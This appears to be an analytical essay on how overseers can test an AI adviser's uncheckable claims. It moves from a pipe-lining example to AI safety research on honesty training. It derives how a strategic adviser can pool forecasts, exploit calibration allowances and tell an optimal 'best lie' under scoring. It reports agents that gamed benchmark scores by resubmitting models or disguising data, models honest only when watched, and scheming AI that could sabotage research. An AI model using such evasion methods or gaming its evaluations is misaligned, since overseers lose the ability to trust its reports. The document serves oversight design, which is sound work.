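In the heat test, the ignorant adviser always predicts a pass, which is right 60% of the time if half of all linings are safe. The honest expert knows whether the lining is safe, so its predictions are right for 90% of safe linings and 70% of bad ones. The 60% in the last row is only an example. Estimating these figures takes some knowledge of how linings behave, which the overseer in Sandroni's theorem doesn't have.

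The department should write the questions itself where it can, because the coin-flip trick depends on the adviser choosing what to rule out. When the adviser proposes a prediction that rules out little, the department can ask for one that rules out more.

| The adviser's prediction | Why it is weak | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| These twenty sections won't crack in exactly this pattern | A guess would almost always be right | At most one of the twenty sections will crack by 2031 |
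| The leak rate will settle down eventually | It has no date and no number | By June 2028 I will state the yearly leak rate to within one percentage point, and it will stay in that range for five years |
| Clean inspections can't rule out later cracks | The adviser never commits itself | After forty clean inspections, I will give the lining a 90% chance of lasting |
| The lining will age in line with our model | Only the adviser can tell whether it did | No section will lose more than a tenth of its thickness by 2031, as measured by the laboratory |

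With the better versions, we still need to check how often a guess would be right. If linings rarely crack within five years, an adviser that knows nothing could predict "at most one of the twenty" and probably be right, so that prediction is no better a test than the original.

The department should also count how many advisers it has tested. An ignorant adviser that is right 60% of the time passes five independent tests about 8% of the time. If the department tests ten such advisers, there is a 55% chance that at least one passes all five. An AI developer can easily produce ten versions of a model and offer the city only the one that passed, so the department also needs to know how many versions the developer tried.

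## How far a knowledgeable adviser can still mislead while passing every check

An adviser that knows how linings age doesn't need to guess, so traps meant for an ignorant adviser won't catch it. It can pass a calibration test and beat a rival's forecasts honestly, then use what it knows to steer the buyer. We need many decisions to measure its exploitable trust, which is the most it can gain this way.

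Suppose a national agency has the adviser report to cities on a hundred new linings, of which 30 are safe and 70 are bad, and only the adviser knows which. A city gains 1 from a safe lining and loses 1 from a bad one, so it buys when it thinks a lining is at least 50% likely to be safe. The adviser gains 1 from every purchase. If the adviser were honest, the cities would buy only the 30 safe linings and gain 30.

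With no checks, the outcome depends on whether the cities believe the adviser. If they do, it calls every lining safe and they buy all hundred, losing 40. If they know its goal, they ignore it and buy none.

### When the overseer can only count messages

The agency can't tell which fifty-year claims are true, but it can count how often the adviser calls a lining safe. Lin and Liu (2022) study this kind of check in *Credible Persuasion*. One of their examples is a university whose overall grade distribution is public, although outsiders can't see how it awards each grade. In their model, a sender promises a rule for what it will say in each case but can secretly break the rule as long as the overall mix of messages stays as promised.

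Suppose the adviser promises to call all 30 safe linings safe, along with 30 bad ones. Half the linings it calls safe are then safe, which is just enough for a city to buy. The adviser sells 60 linings, twice as many as an honest one would. The cities gain 30 and lose 30, so they do no better than if they had bought nothing. The adviser can't sell more than this to cities that know its rule, because 30 safe linings can't make up half of any larger group. This is an example of what economists call Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a rule that the listener knows.

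Whether the adviser keeps its promise depends on what else it wants. Lin and Liu describe a used-car dealer who would rather keep her good cars if she can sell bad ones in their place. She can label 60 bad cars as good and hold back all 30 good ones without changing the number of cars labeled good. Buyers who expect this buy nothing, and Lin and Liu prove that no rule she could promise would change that. A school that gains more from placing a strong student than a weak one has no reason to make a similar swap, so employers can believe its promise.

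An adviser that earns the same from every sale neither gains nor loses by swapping safe linings for bad ones. Because it gains nothing, Lin and Liu count any rule it promises as credible. But if the manufacturer could sell its safe linings abroad for slightly more, the adviser might label 60 bad ones as safe. Cities that trusted the count would then lose 60, and the agency would see the same 60 reports as before.

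Lin and Liu assume that the adviser must keep to the promised mix of messages. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, shows how a listener can enforce that mix without ever learning what was true. The listener divides time into long blocks and sets a quota for each message. In a block of a hundred linings, the agency might accept "safe" 60 times and treat any further "safe" as "unsafe". If the adviser uses up its 40 reports of "unsafe" first, the agency treats any further "unsafe" as "safe".

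Jain proves that a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the truth can do as well as if it could fully commit to a persuasion scheme. Here that is 60 sales. The quota even helps the adviser, because without it, cities that know what the adviser wants would ignore its advice.

The size of the quota matters a great deal. In one of Jain's examples, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gains 2 if the lawmaker enacts the second reform, 1 if he enacts the first and nothing if he enacts neither. He enacts a reform only if he is at least 75% sure that it is the good one.

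| How often the lawmaker expects a recommendation of the second reform | The think tank's best average payoff | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't keep count | 1 | His doubts cancel its advantage from pushing the second reform |
| Half the time | 1.5 | Tells the truth |
| Two thirds of the time | 1.67 | Always recommends the second reform when it is good, and a third of the time when it isn't |

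So the agency should set its quota at the true share of safe linings, if it knows that share. With a quota of 30, the adviser can sell only 30 linings and gains nothing by choosing bad ones, though it still has no strong reason to choose the safe ones.

The result also depends on the listener keeping to the quota against his own judgement, for example by rejecting the last lining in a block even though he believes the report. Earlier work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos required each player to act in its own interest at every moment, and under that standard, repetition doesn't help a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the truth. An agency could bind itself to the quota with a written procedure.

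Counting can reveal more when the truth tends to stay the same from one year to the next. If a factory that made a sound lining last year will probably make another this year, the agency can also check how often one "safe" follows another. Jain gives an example in which counting pairs of messages gives the listener a higher payoff than counting single messages can. But if each lining's safety is independent of the one before, no test of the messages can catch an adviser that keeps to the promised mix.

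### Forecasts that are calibrated but pooled

If the agency can also find out afterwards which linings were safe, as it could for claims that resolve quickly, it can test whether the adviser's forecasts are calibrated. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, ask how much an expert who knows the true probabilities can still gain under such a test. They prove that, over the long run, the expert can pass while merging different cases in any way it likes and giving each merged group its average probability, but it can't pass with forecasts more extreme than the true probabilities.

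Truthful forecasts would be 100% for the 30 safe linings and 0% for the 70 bad ones. The adviser can instead give 50% to all the safe linings and to 30 of the bad ones, and 0% to the remaining 40. Half of the linings rated 50% turn out to be safe, and none of those rated 0% do, so the adviser is perfectly calibrated. The cities act on 60 linings instead of 30. Learning the truth about every lining therefore helps the agency more than a quota of 60 would only by preventing the adviser from swapping the safe linings for bad ones.

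Jain and Perchet illustrate the limits with an example in which each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A forecaster who blurs these into 60% and 40% also passes. One who says 100% and 0% fails, because it doesn't always rain after rain.

An ignorant adviser could pass too, but it wouldn't sell anything. If its forecasts are unrelated to which linings are safe, each comes true 30% of the time, so to pass it has to say 30% for every lining. The misleading adviser needs to know which linings are safe so it can mix in the right number of bad ones.

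The proof assumes that the penalty for failing the test is more than about 2.4 times a measure of the most the expert can earn in a period. If the penalty is smaller, the expert may do better by failing now and then. Jain and Perchet also show that someone who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as if they had always taken the same action. This holds for the cities, whose 60 purchases earn them zero, as buying nothing would have.

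This works even if the cities don't know that 30% of linings are safe. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang and Fang, 2025) assumes no shared starting belief and requires only that forecasts be right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same decision. With a single decision-maker, its method gives a sender that learns from past data the same payoff as one that knew all the odds from the start.

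The cities can recover some of the loss by requiring a forecast above 50% before they buy. If they buy only when the forecast is at least t, a calibrated adviser can sell at most 30/t linings.

| Forecast at which cities buy | Linings sold | Bad ones among them | Cities' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| 95% | about 32 | about 2 | about 28 |

Committing to a 75% threshold works against an adviser that knows everything, but it can also prevent an honest adviser that knows less from persuading the city to buy. If the adviser knows only the heat test result, a pass raises its belief from 30% to 56%. The city would gain on average by buying at 56%, but its commitment would rule that out.

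### What a small error allowance gives away

An overseer can't require perfect calibration, because even honest forecasts miss by chance. If an honest adviser gives each of 60 linings a 50% chance of being safe, the share that turn out to be safe will typically differ from 50% by six or seven points. The overseer has to allow some error, and a dishonest adviser can deliberately err by up to that amount.

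Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, work out the best way to do this. They measure the error by the average gap between the forecast and how often the event happens, and call the allowed amount ε. When someone decides between two actions and the adviser always wants the same one, the adviser should report the threshold forecast for as many cases as the allowance permits. In our example, it gives 50% to the 30 safe linings and to m bad ones. The average overstatement across all hundred linings is then

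$$\frac{0.5\,(30+m)-30}{100}=\varepsilon$$

so m is 30 + 200ε, and the adviser sells 60 + 200ε linings.

| Allowed error, ε | Linings sold | Share of them that are safe | Cities' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 70 | 43% | −10 |
| 0.10 | 80 | 38% | −20 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 30% | −40 |

With any allowance, cities that take the forecasts at face value do worse than they would with no adviser. Even an allowance of 0.05 lets through ten more bad linings per hundred. Feng and Tang also construct a case in which a small allowance leaves the decision-maker better off, so the harm isn't a general law.

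They find that the best forecasts exaggerate only at the extremes and are exactly right in between. In the lining example, all the error falls on forecasts of exactly 50%, the threshold at which cities start to buy. The agency should therefore test that group separately, instead of averaging its error with the error of forecasts nobody acts on. It should also be suspicious if many forecasts fall exactly on the threshold.

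### The best lie when linked predictions are scored

A Brier score penalises pooling, although a calibration check doesn't. Truthful forecasts for the hundred linings would score 0, while the pooled ones score 0.15 on average. But the agency can't score the fifty-year claims directly, so it has to score the predictions linked to them.

Suppose the adviser raises its stated probability of C by x. Through the identity that links P(E) to P(C), each linked forecast then has to move by kx, which worsens its expected Brier score by k²x². With n linked predictions, each scored with weight w, the expected loss is nwk²x². If the adviser gains g for each unit by which it raises the claim, its net gain is

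$$gx-nwk^2x^2$$

This is largest where the extra gain from a slightly bigger lie, g, equals the extra loss, 2nwk²x. The best lie is therefore

$$x^*=\frac{g}{2nwk^2}$$

and it earns the adviser gx*/2. With g = 1, w = 10 and five predictions, link strength makes an enormous difference.

| Link strength, k | Best lie, x* | Adviser's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
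| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At a link strength of 0.1, the adviser does best by claiming to be certain that a lining is sound when it knows the lining is bad. To limit the lie to three points, as with the strong link, the agency would need 180 predictions instead of five, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the link strength, k.

As long as g is above zero, the adviser can always benefit from a small enough lie, because its gain grows in proportion to the size of the lie while its loss grows with the square of that size.

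### When the gain depends on crossing a line

The formula assumes that the adviser gains a little from every extra point of confidence. But a city either buys or it doesn't, so the adviser gains nothing until its stated probability reaches the threshold. If a sale is worth G, the adviser gains by lying whenever its true belief is less than √(G/(nwk²)) below the threshold. With G = 1 and the same five strong predictions, that is 24 points. The adviser tells the truth about a lining it thinks is 20% likely to be safe, but it reports 50% for any lining it thinks is between 26% and 50% likely to be safe.

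Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, analyses experts who have a stake in the decision their forecasts inform. In his example, a mayor will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely enough, and the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the banquet hall. The mayor can cancel the forecaster's bias by paying her extra, on top of her ordinary score, when the ceremony stays in the park. If the extra payment equals what she would gain from the move indoors, she earns most by telling the truth.

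This requires the mayor to know how much the banquet is worth to her. Boutilier shows that if he knows it only roughly, he can still limit how far she will misreport. If the agency could offset all but 0.1 of the adviser's gain from a sale, the 24 points would shrink to about 7. With an AI adviser, though, the agency may not even know which decision the adviser prefers.

The adviser is certain which of the hundred linings are bad, so to sell a bad one it has to raise its report on that lining from 0 to 50%. With five predictions, it loses 12.5k² by doing this, which is more than the value of a sale only if k is above about 0.28.

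| Check | Linings sold | Cities' gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, and cities believe the adviser | 100 | −40 |
| "Safe" at most 60 times, or exact calibration | 60 | 0 |
| Calibration with an allowance of 0.05 | 70 | −10 |
| Five linked predictions, k = 0.1 | 100 | −40 |
| Five linked predictions, k = 0.6 | 30 | 30 |

The last row assumes that every bad lining has the same link strength, but linings that leach pass the heat test as often as safe ones. If a quarter of the bad linings leach, the adviser can call all the leaching ones safe without lowering its score. It then sells about 47 linings, of which 17 are bad, and the cities gain 13 instead of 30.

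The scoring would even penalize an honest adviser here. If it reports that a leaching lining has no chance of being safe, the identity implies a 30% forecast for a test that the lining will pass 90% of the time. Over five such predictions, the penalty for telling the truth is 18. The agency can avoid this by asking whether the lining will crack and whether it will leach as two questions, each with its own tests.

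### How many predictions it takes to catch a lie

Scoring makes a lie expensive, but the agency may also want to prove that the adviser lied. If the adviser overstates similar claims by x, its linked forecasts will be too high by kx on average. Suppose the outcomes are close to even odds, and the agency wants at most a 5% chance of accusing an honest adviser of overstating and an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. It then needs about

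$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 0.25}{(kx)^2}\approx\frac{1.55}{(kx)^2}$$

independent predictions.

| Link strength, k | Claims overstated by 0.5 | By 0.25 | By 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 69 | 430 |
| 0.3 | 69 | 275 | 1,720 |
| 0.1 | 620 | 2,470 | 15,500 |

The smaller figures of 11 and 400 given earlier for a 0.5 overstatement make the expected gap only twice its standard error, so a test that requires a gap that large would miss the lie about half the time.

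These numbers are for an adviser that overstates every claim. If it overstates only one in ten, the average gap is a tenth as large, and the agency needs about 1,700 predictions instead of 17. The agency can get by with far fewer if it first sorts the claims by how much the adviser stands to gain from overstating them, then tests the claims with the most to gain separately.

Scoring and detection work best on different lies. When the uncheckable claim is strongly linked to the checkable predictions, scoring limits the adviser's best lie to about three points, which is too small to matter much but would take more than five thousand predictions to prove. When the links are weak, the scoring penalty is too small to deter even the largest possible lie, and five predictions have almost no chance of exposing it.

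### Whether the assumptions hold

The best-lie formula assumes that the adviser cares about its score, and w measures how much. If the score arrives too late to matter to the adviser, w is near zero and no number of predictions restrains it.

Even an adviser that cares about its score may discount scores that arrive later. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that this makes a proper scoring rule improper when one outcome would be known sooner than the other. Its example is a best-of-three match, which may be over after two games. Suppose a bad lining would crack within a year, a sound one would be confirmed only after five, and the adviser values a score 10% less for each year of delay. The score for a sound lining then carries only 66% of the weight of the score for a cracked one. If the adviser believes the lining has a 70% chance of being sound, it does best to report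 60%. Risk aversion can distort forecasts further.

The formula also assumes that the agency has measured the likelihoods, because an adviser that supplies them can lie without penalty. Rough measurements still leave it some room to do so. If both likelihoods could be δ lower than the agency's estimates, the adviser can argue for the lower values and raise its claim by δ/k without changing its forecast. With an uncertainty of five points, it can raise the claim by about 8 points at a link strength of 0.6 and by 50 at 0.1. Measuring a pass rate near one half that precisely takes about 400 samples, and weaker links need more because their likelihoods must be measured more precisely to limit the adviser to the same exaggeration.

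Independent outcomes matter more for catching a lie than for deterring it. Correlation between outcomes doesn't change the adviser's expected loss, which is the sum of its expected losses on each prediction. But 17 pipes sprayed from one batch may all pass or fail together, in which case they provide little more evidence than one pipe. If the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.5, any number of them provides no more evidence than two independent ones. The predictions used to catch a lie should therefore cover different batches, laboratories and cities.

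### Misleading with true statements

Besides misstating or blurring a probability, an adviser can mislead by choosing which true things to mention. Suppose twenty laboratories have run the heat test on a lining, and the adviser reports only five of the results, all of them real passes. The department starts by giving the lining an even chance of being safe, and assumes a safe lining is three times as likely to pass as a bad one. If the tests are independent, five passes multiply the odds by 243, and the department becomes 99.6% sure that the lining is safe.

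A bad lining passes a test 30% of the time, so twenty tests of one have a 76% chance of producing at least five passes for the adviser to choose from. If the adviser would have shown five passes whenever it could find them, the department should be only 57% sure that the lining is good. Checking the adviser's statements would find no errors, so its score would not fall.

The department can counter this trick by asking how many tests there were. The adviser then has to reveal the number or tell a lie that the laboratories could expose. If the adviser won't show the other fifteen results, the department should assume that those tests failed. Asking for relevant facts that the department has never thought of is harder, and a rival adviser with the opposite motive may help with those.

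Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this freedom in debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue before a judge who knows less than they do. A debater may choose arguments that promote something else even when the judge reaches the right verdict. In their example, a debater correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that points to neglected maintenance as the cause, although nobody has asked about the cause or checked it.

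They also describe a search problem that works the same way. Suppose the department asks for one leaking joint, and there are leaks on both sides of the city. An adviser trying to discredit the contractor who worked in the north can look there first. The joint it names does leak, but the department may be misled about where the leaks are.

Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a debate in which one side gives a probability for each step of a long calculation and the other can challenge any step. A debater can shift every probability slightly in one direction, too little for a challenge to succeed, and still win about as often as before. These shifts convey information about a side issue, and that information adds up over the steps. But the shift that is sure to go unpunished is at most 0.04 percentage points per step, and by their formula it could take millions of steps to convey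 much.

One paper proposes letting the challenger object to a consistent tilt across many recent steps. Over a window of 100 steps, this catches a tilt ten times smaller than a check of one step would. An honest debater still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose tilt is large enough to catch wins less than 1%. The judge must do more work, and smaller tilts still go undetected. The paper has no experiments, and its proof covers only this type of tilt, so a debater that leaves out inconvenient facts may pass the new check.

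In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true fragments of news to suggest rumours without stating them. Twelve of the 14 language models tested accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time, although no single fragment established them. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five copies of a model voted or another model reviewed their reports.

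Some of those rumours may have been true, and a news feed is different from an engineering report. Still, an overseer shouldn't expect several AI reviewers to notice a missing fact if they all read the same selection. The claims "this city has used the lining since 1998" and "this city's leaks fell by a third" may both be true, even if the leaks fell because the city lowered its water pressure.

Looking inside the adviser may not solve this either. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to flag statements that the model believes are false. In principle, this could expose a lie about the fiftieth year, even though nobody can check the claim from outside. But the paper explicitly excludes true statements that mislead.

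### Where the room stays wide

Weak links are the most common difficulty, because many long-term claims make little difference to what happens this year. The agency can sometimes compensate with more predictions, but it needs 36 times as many at a link strength of 0.1 as at 0.6, and a city choosing one lining will rarely have that many.

A decision the adviser will face only once is hard to protect, even with strong links. Suppose one contract is worth 40 to the adviser, and it knows the lining is bad. With five predictions at a link strength of 0.6, the weight on each score has to rise from 10 to about 89 to make the lie unprofitable. An honest adviser with a safe lining would then lose about 40 on average through chance alone, as much as the contract is worth. A fixed payment could cover the average loss, but the adviser's score would still typically vary by almost 50 in either direction.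 Few developers would accept those terms, and catching the lie afterwards doesn't help if the adviser has no further business to lose.

For a claim with no checkable consequences, k is zero and the best-lie formula sets no limit. The city can then rely only on its prior trust in the adviser, however good the adviser's record on other questions.

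## A worked case: an AI system's advice on AI safety research

An AI developer wants its next model to be honest and asks an AI research system how to train it. The system recommends a training method, M, and claims that M will keep the model honest even in situations nobody can stage beforehand. The developer's safety team is the overseer and must decide before the model's release whether to rely on M.

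In one such situation, a model has gained control of the software that monitors it and could lie without anybody finding out. The team can simulate this, but a capable model may recognise the simulation and behave well for that reason. Giving a model real control to see what it does would be dangerous. The team has the same problem as the water department, but no obvious equivalent of the hot water that ages a lining in four months.

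### What the claim implies

The team can still write down what it would expect to see if the claim, C, were true. It also needs to consider how C could be false, because different failures would produce different evidence. M might teach the model only how to answer the tests it trained on, or it might make the model honest only when somebody could catch a lie.

All the numbers in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

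| Consequence | Probability if C is true | If M is ineffective | If M makes the model selectively honest | k against ineffectiveness | k against selective honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M removes a dishonest habit that other people planted in a copy of the model without telling the adviser | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| On the next model, M reduces lying in a new test by the amount the adviser predicted, say 30% to 50% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
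| The adviser's answers about five similar methods, given in separate sessions, fit its claim about M | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| The model tells the truth when it controls its own monitoring | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

To plant a habit, researchers might train a copy of the model to hide its mistakes on one kind of task. The adviser doesn't know which habit they chose, so it can't tailor M to that habit. Since a strategic adviser can make its answers fit together, agreement among them has a link strength of zero here. The last consequence has by far the strongest link to selective honesty, but the team can't observe it before the release and might not notice a lie afterwards.

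Suppose the team plants four habits and takes three measurements on the next model. When link strengths differ, the best-lie formula uses the sum of their squares:

$$x^*=\frac{g}{2w\sum_i k_i^2}$$

With g = 1 and w = 10, as before, the seven predictions limit the adviser's best lie about an ineffective method to about 4 percentage points. For a method that makes the model selectively honest, the formula gives 105 points, more than the whole scale, so an adviser that knows M has this fault does best to claim that M is certain to work. Limiting this lie to 4 points would take more than 120 planted habits instead of four.

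The team learns just as unevenly from good results. Suppose it starts by giving C a 50% probability and each failure 25%. If all seven predictions come true and the outcomes are independent, the probability of C rises to about 81%. The probability that M is ineffective falls to about 0.1%, but the probability of selective honesty falls only to 18%.

### Research that has a score

Current AI systems can already do much of the measurable part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten model failures measurable with public benchmarks, including deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests.

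For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions. They had to describe each method in writing before seeing its result, so they couldn't rewrite their reasons afterwards.

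For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The researchers then audited the selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might draw out bad behaviour in another. The trained models did better on almost every failure.

The agents' methods also beat those proposed by people. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers proposed methods, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human one in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

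For an overseer, the most useful results show that one score can predict very little about another, even when both tests are meant to measure the same kind of failure in the same model. In one experiment, the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document take over a model. Their best method closed 71% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt injection benchmarks it closed 2% and −12%, meaning the model got worse on the second. Three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their average change on the benchmarks they hadn't worked on was close to zero.

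Working on several benchmarks at once produced methods that carried over better, but even then the link weakened near the top. Petri's scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. Chen and colleagues compared the audit scores of methods from different parts of the agents' rankings:

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
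| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking, and going from there to the top brought little or none. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle the question, which Chen and colleagues leave open. But an adviser will recommend the method with the highest score, and proxies often become less reliable once somebody optimizes for them. If the safety team estimates link strengths from ordinary methods, it may overestimate how strong that score is as evidence.

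The study also checked whether the training had damaged the models' other abilities. Every selected method passed, yet the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The tests were too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. So "M passed the capability check" is true, but it is only weak evidence that M left the models' other abilities intact.

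In further experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues checked for something close to selective honesty. They rejected methods that made a model show more signs of recognising an audit, scored from 1 for no sign to 10 for a model that says unprompted that it is being tested. A model that recognises the test without mentioning it would presumably score 1, so passing this check does little to rule out the failure that worries the safety team most.

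One experiment resembles the prediction about the next model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its audit score to 65% within about 60 hours. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scores 72%. In this experiment the agent was trying to improve the audit score itself, which had been the final test in the main experiment. Anthropic calls the work "early positive signals" and says nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

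Some agents also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, 26 of them because the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents disguised training data that imitated a benchmark. Only one flagged method reached the top three in its ranking, and none was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported. They caution that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed the flagged cases, so the reviewer may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

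### Research that has no score

The same model did much worse when it had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

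They rejected both papers. One, on controlling the personas that language models adopt, scored 2 out of 6. The other, on detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data, scored 1. The agents had done nearly all the engineering themselves, run hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result, so their numbers would have passed a check.

But the conclusions didn't follow from the numbers. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. It then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

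The safety team's claim also generalizes from a few results. An adviser that recommends M concludes from a few successes that M will work everywhere, just as the detector agent concluded from a few failures that nothing would work anywhere. In both cases, every experiment can be correct even though the general claim is wrong.

The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own review procedure never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise bad research or reject everything. If they reject everything, a rejection has a Bayes factor of 1, which means it is no evidence that a paper is bad.

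Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better case. Some helper agents invented or misreported results, but the main agent caught this each time. This matters for the choice of checks, because a penalty for lying does not stop an adviser from honestly misjudging what its evidence proves. The best-lie formula assumes that the adviser knows the truth, so it does not cover such mistakes.

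Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves out of control, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The researchers repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. They plan to test newer models on more papers.

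We can't attribute the whole difference between the two studies to scoring, because the tasks, tools and judges differed too. But the comparison gives the safety team a reason not to trust an adviser on one kind of work just because it did well on the other. An adviser that has found the best method on ten benchmarks has shown that it can improve a number, but the claim about M also depends on judging what that number means.

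### Can measurable work help with the rest?

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, makes new predictions that come true, or follows from correct mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can't rely on experiments or proofs and mostly have to think about the argument.

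The automated researchers were doing number-go-up work, and the two rejected papers were attempts at normal science. The claim about M needs both, as well as conceptual work. Improving an honesty benchmark is number-go-up work, and testing M on planted habits is normal science. Deciding what those results imply for a model that controls its own monitoring is largely conceptual.

Carlsmith thinks we have "a real shot" at automating this work safely. He expects people can evaluate experimental research fairly well, because science has a good record of doing so. Once AI systems can do a lot of it, they can use experiments to improve the methods for judging other research. For example, they could study how behaviour carries over from tasks we can check to tasks we can't, or develop ways to detect a model secretly working against its developers.

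For the safety team, this could mean having AI researchers build hundreds of models with planted habits and find out which planted habits resemble those that develop on their own. If that worked, the link strengths in the table would become measurements. Similarly, Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster to predict which new failures appear in one generation of models, using only what people knew about the previous generation, and checking its predictions against history.

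Carlsmith also lists many ways this could fail. If the AIs doing the research are scheming, they might sabotage the work or hold back good ideas. Even if they aren't, time and money might run out.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, are more pessimistic. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. Their main reason is that people make systematic errors when judging some of the tasks involved. Training an AI system on human approval then removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

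Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is certain if the next model is safe and has a 50% chance if it isn't. If the papers are independent, their combined Bayes factor is 1,024 in favour of safety. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption they all share is false, and that all ten results would then look good whether or not the model was safe. The Bayes factor falls to about 10. The researchers think shared assumptions like this will be common when copies of one AI system write the papers, and hard for reviewers to spot.

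Other sciences have the same weaknesses, but later experiments and practical failures usually correct them. In AI safety research, people might discover that an assessment was overconfident only after releasing a dangerous model.

The two sides disagree mostly about whether a link measured on past models will hold for the next one. If selective honesty develops gradually, older models should show early forms of it that experiments could study. If it first appears in a model that is good at recognising tests, there will be no earlier cases to learn from, and a link that looked strong in every previous generation could disappear without warning. Bowkis and colleagues give a related example, in which a model learns to influence its own training and all the studies that had assumed this was impossible fail at the same time.

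The evidence to settle this doesn't exist yet, but Bowkis and colleagues suggest how to collect some of it. Researchers could give agents problems that people solved only after the agents' training cutoff, or have non-experts judge work that experts can check. Either would show how often conclusions that looked sound to the overseer turned out to be right. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is similar, and its first two results were both rejections. A safety team would need many more results to estimate a base rate for its own adviser.

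### Accept, ask for another consequence, or treat as unsupported

Suppose all seven predictions about M came true, so the team is about 81% confident in C. If a release gains 1 when the model is honest and loses L when it isn't, the team should accept the claim only if L is below about 4.4. L may be that low for a model that recommends films, but this is very unlikely for a model that will run the developer's servers, where a lie could do far more harm than the release would do good. The same results can therefore justify relying on M for one use but not for another.

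If the stakes are too high, the team should ask for another consequence, and the table shows which kind it needs. Another ordinary benchmark would mostly add evidence against ineffectiveness, which the team has already almost ruled out. A better test would target selective honesty. Without telling the adviser, people could train copies of the model to lie only when some cue, such as a notice that logging is off, suggests that nobody will check.

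Suppose M removes such a habit 70% of the time if C is true and 40% of the time if M makes models selectively honest. Four such tests would reduce the adviser's best lie about selective honesty from the whole scale to about 12 points. If M passed all four, the team's belief in C would rise to about 98%, and the team could accept the claim if L was below about 41.

These figures assume that planted habits respond to training as natural ones do. If there is a 10% chance that they don't, and that M would remove the planted ones just as often either way, the limit on L falls to about 23. Someone other than the adviser should estimate that chance, along with the two removal rates.

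If M removed none of the first four planted habits, the team's belief in C would fall from 50% to about 1%, and the team should reject C without waiting for the next model.

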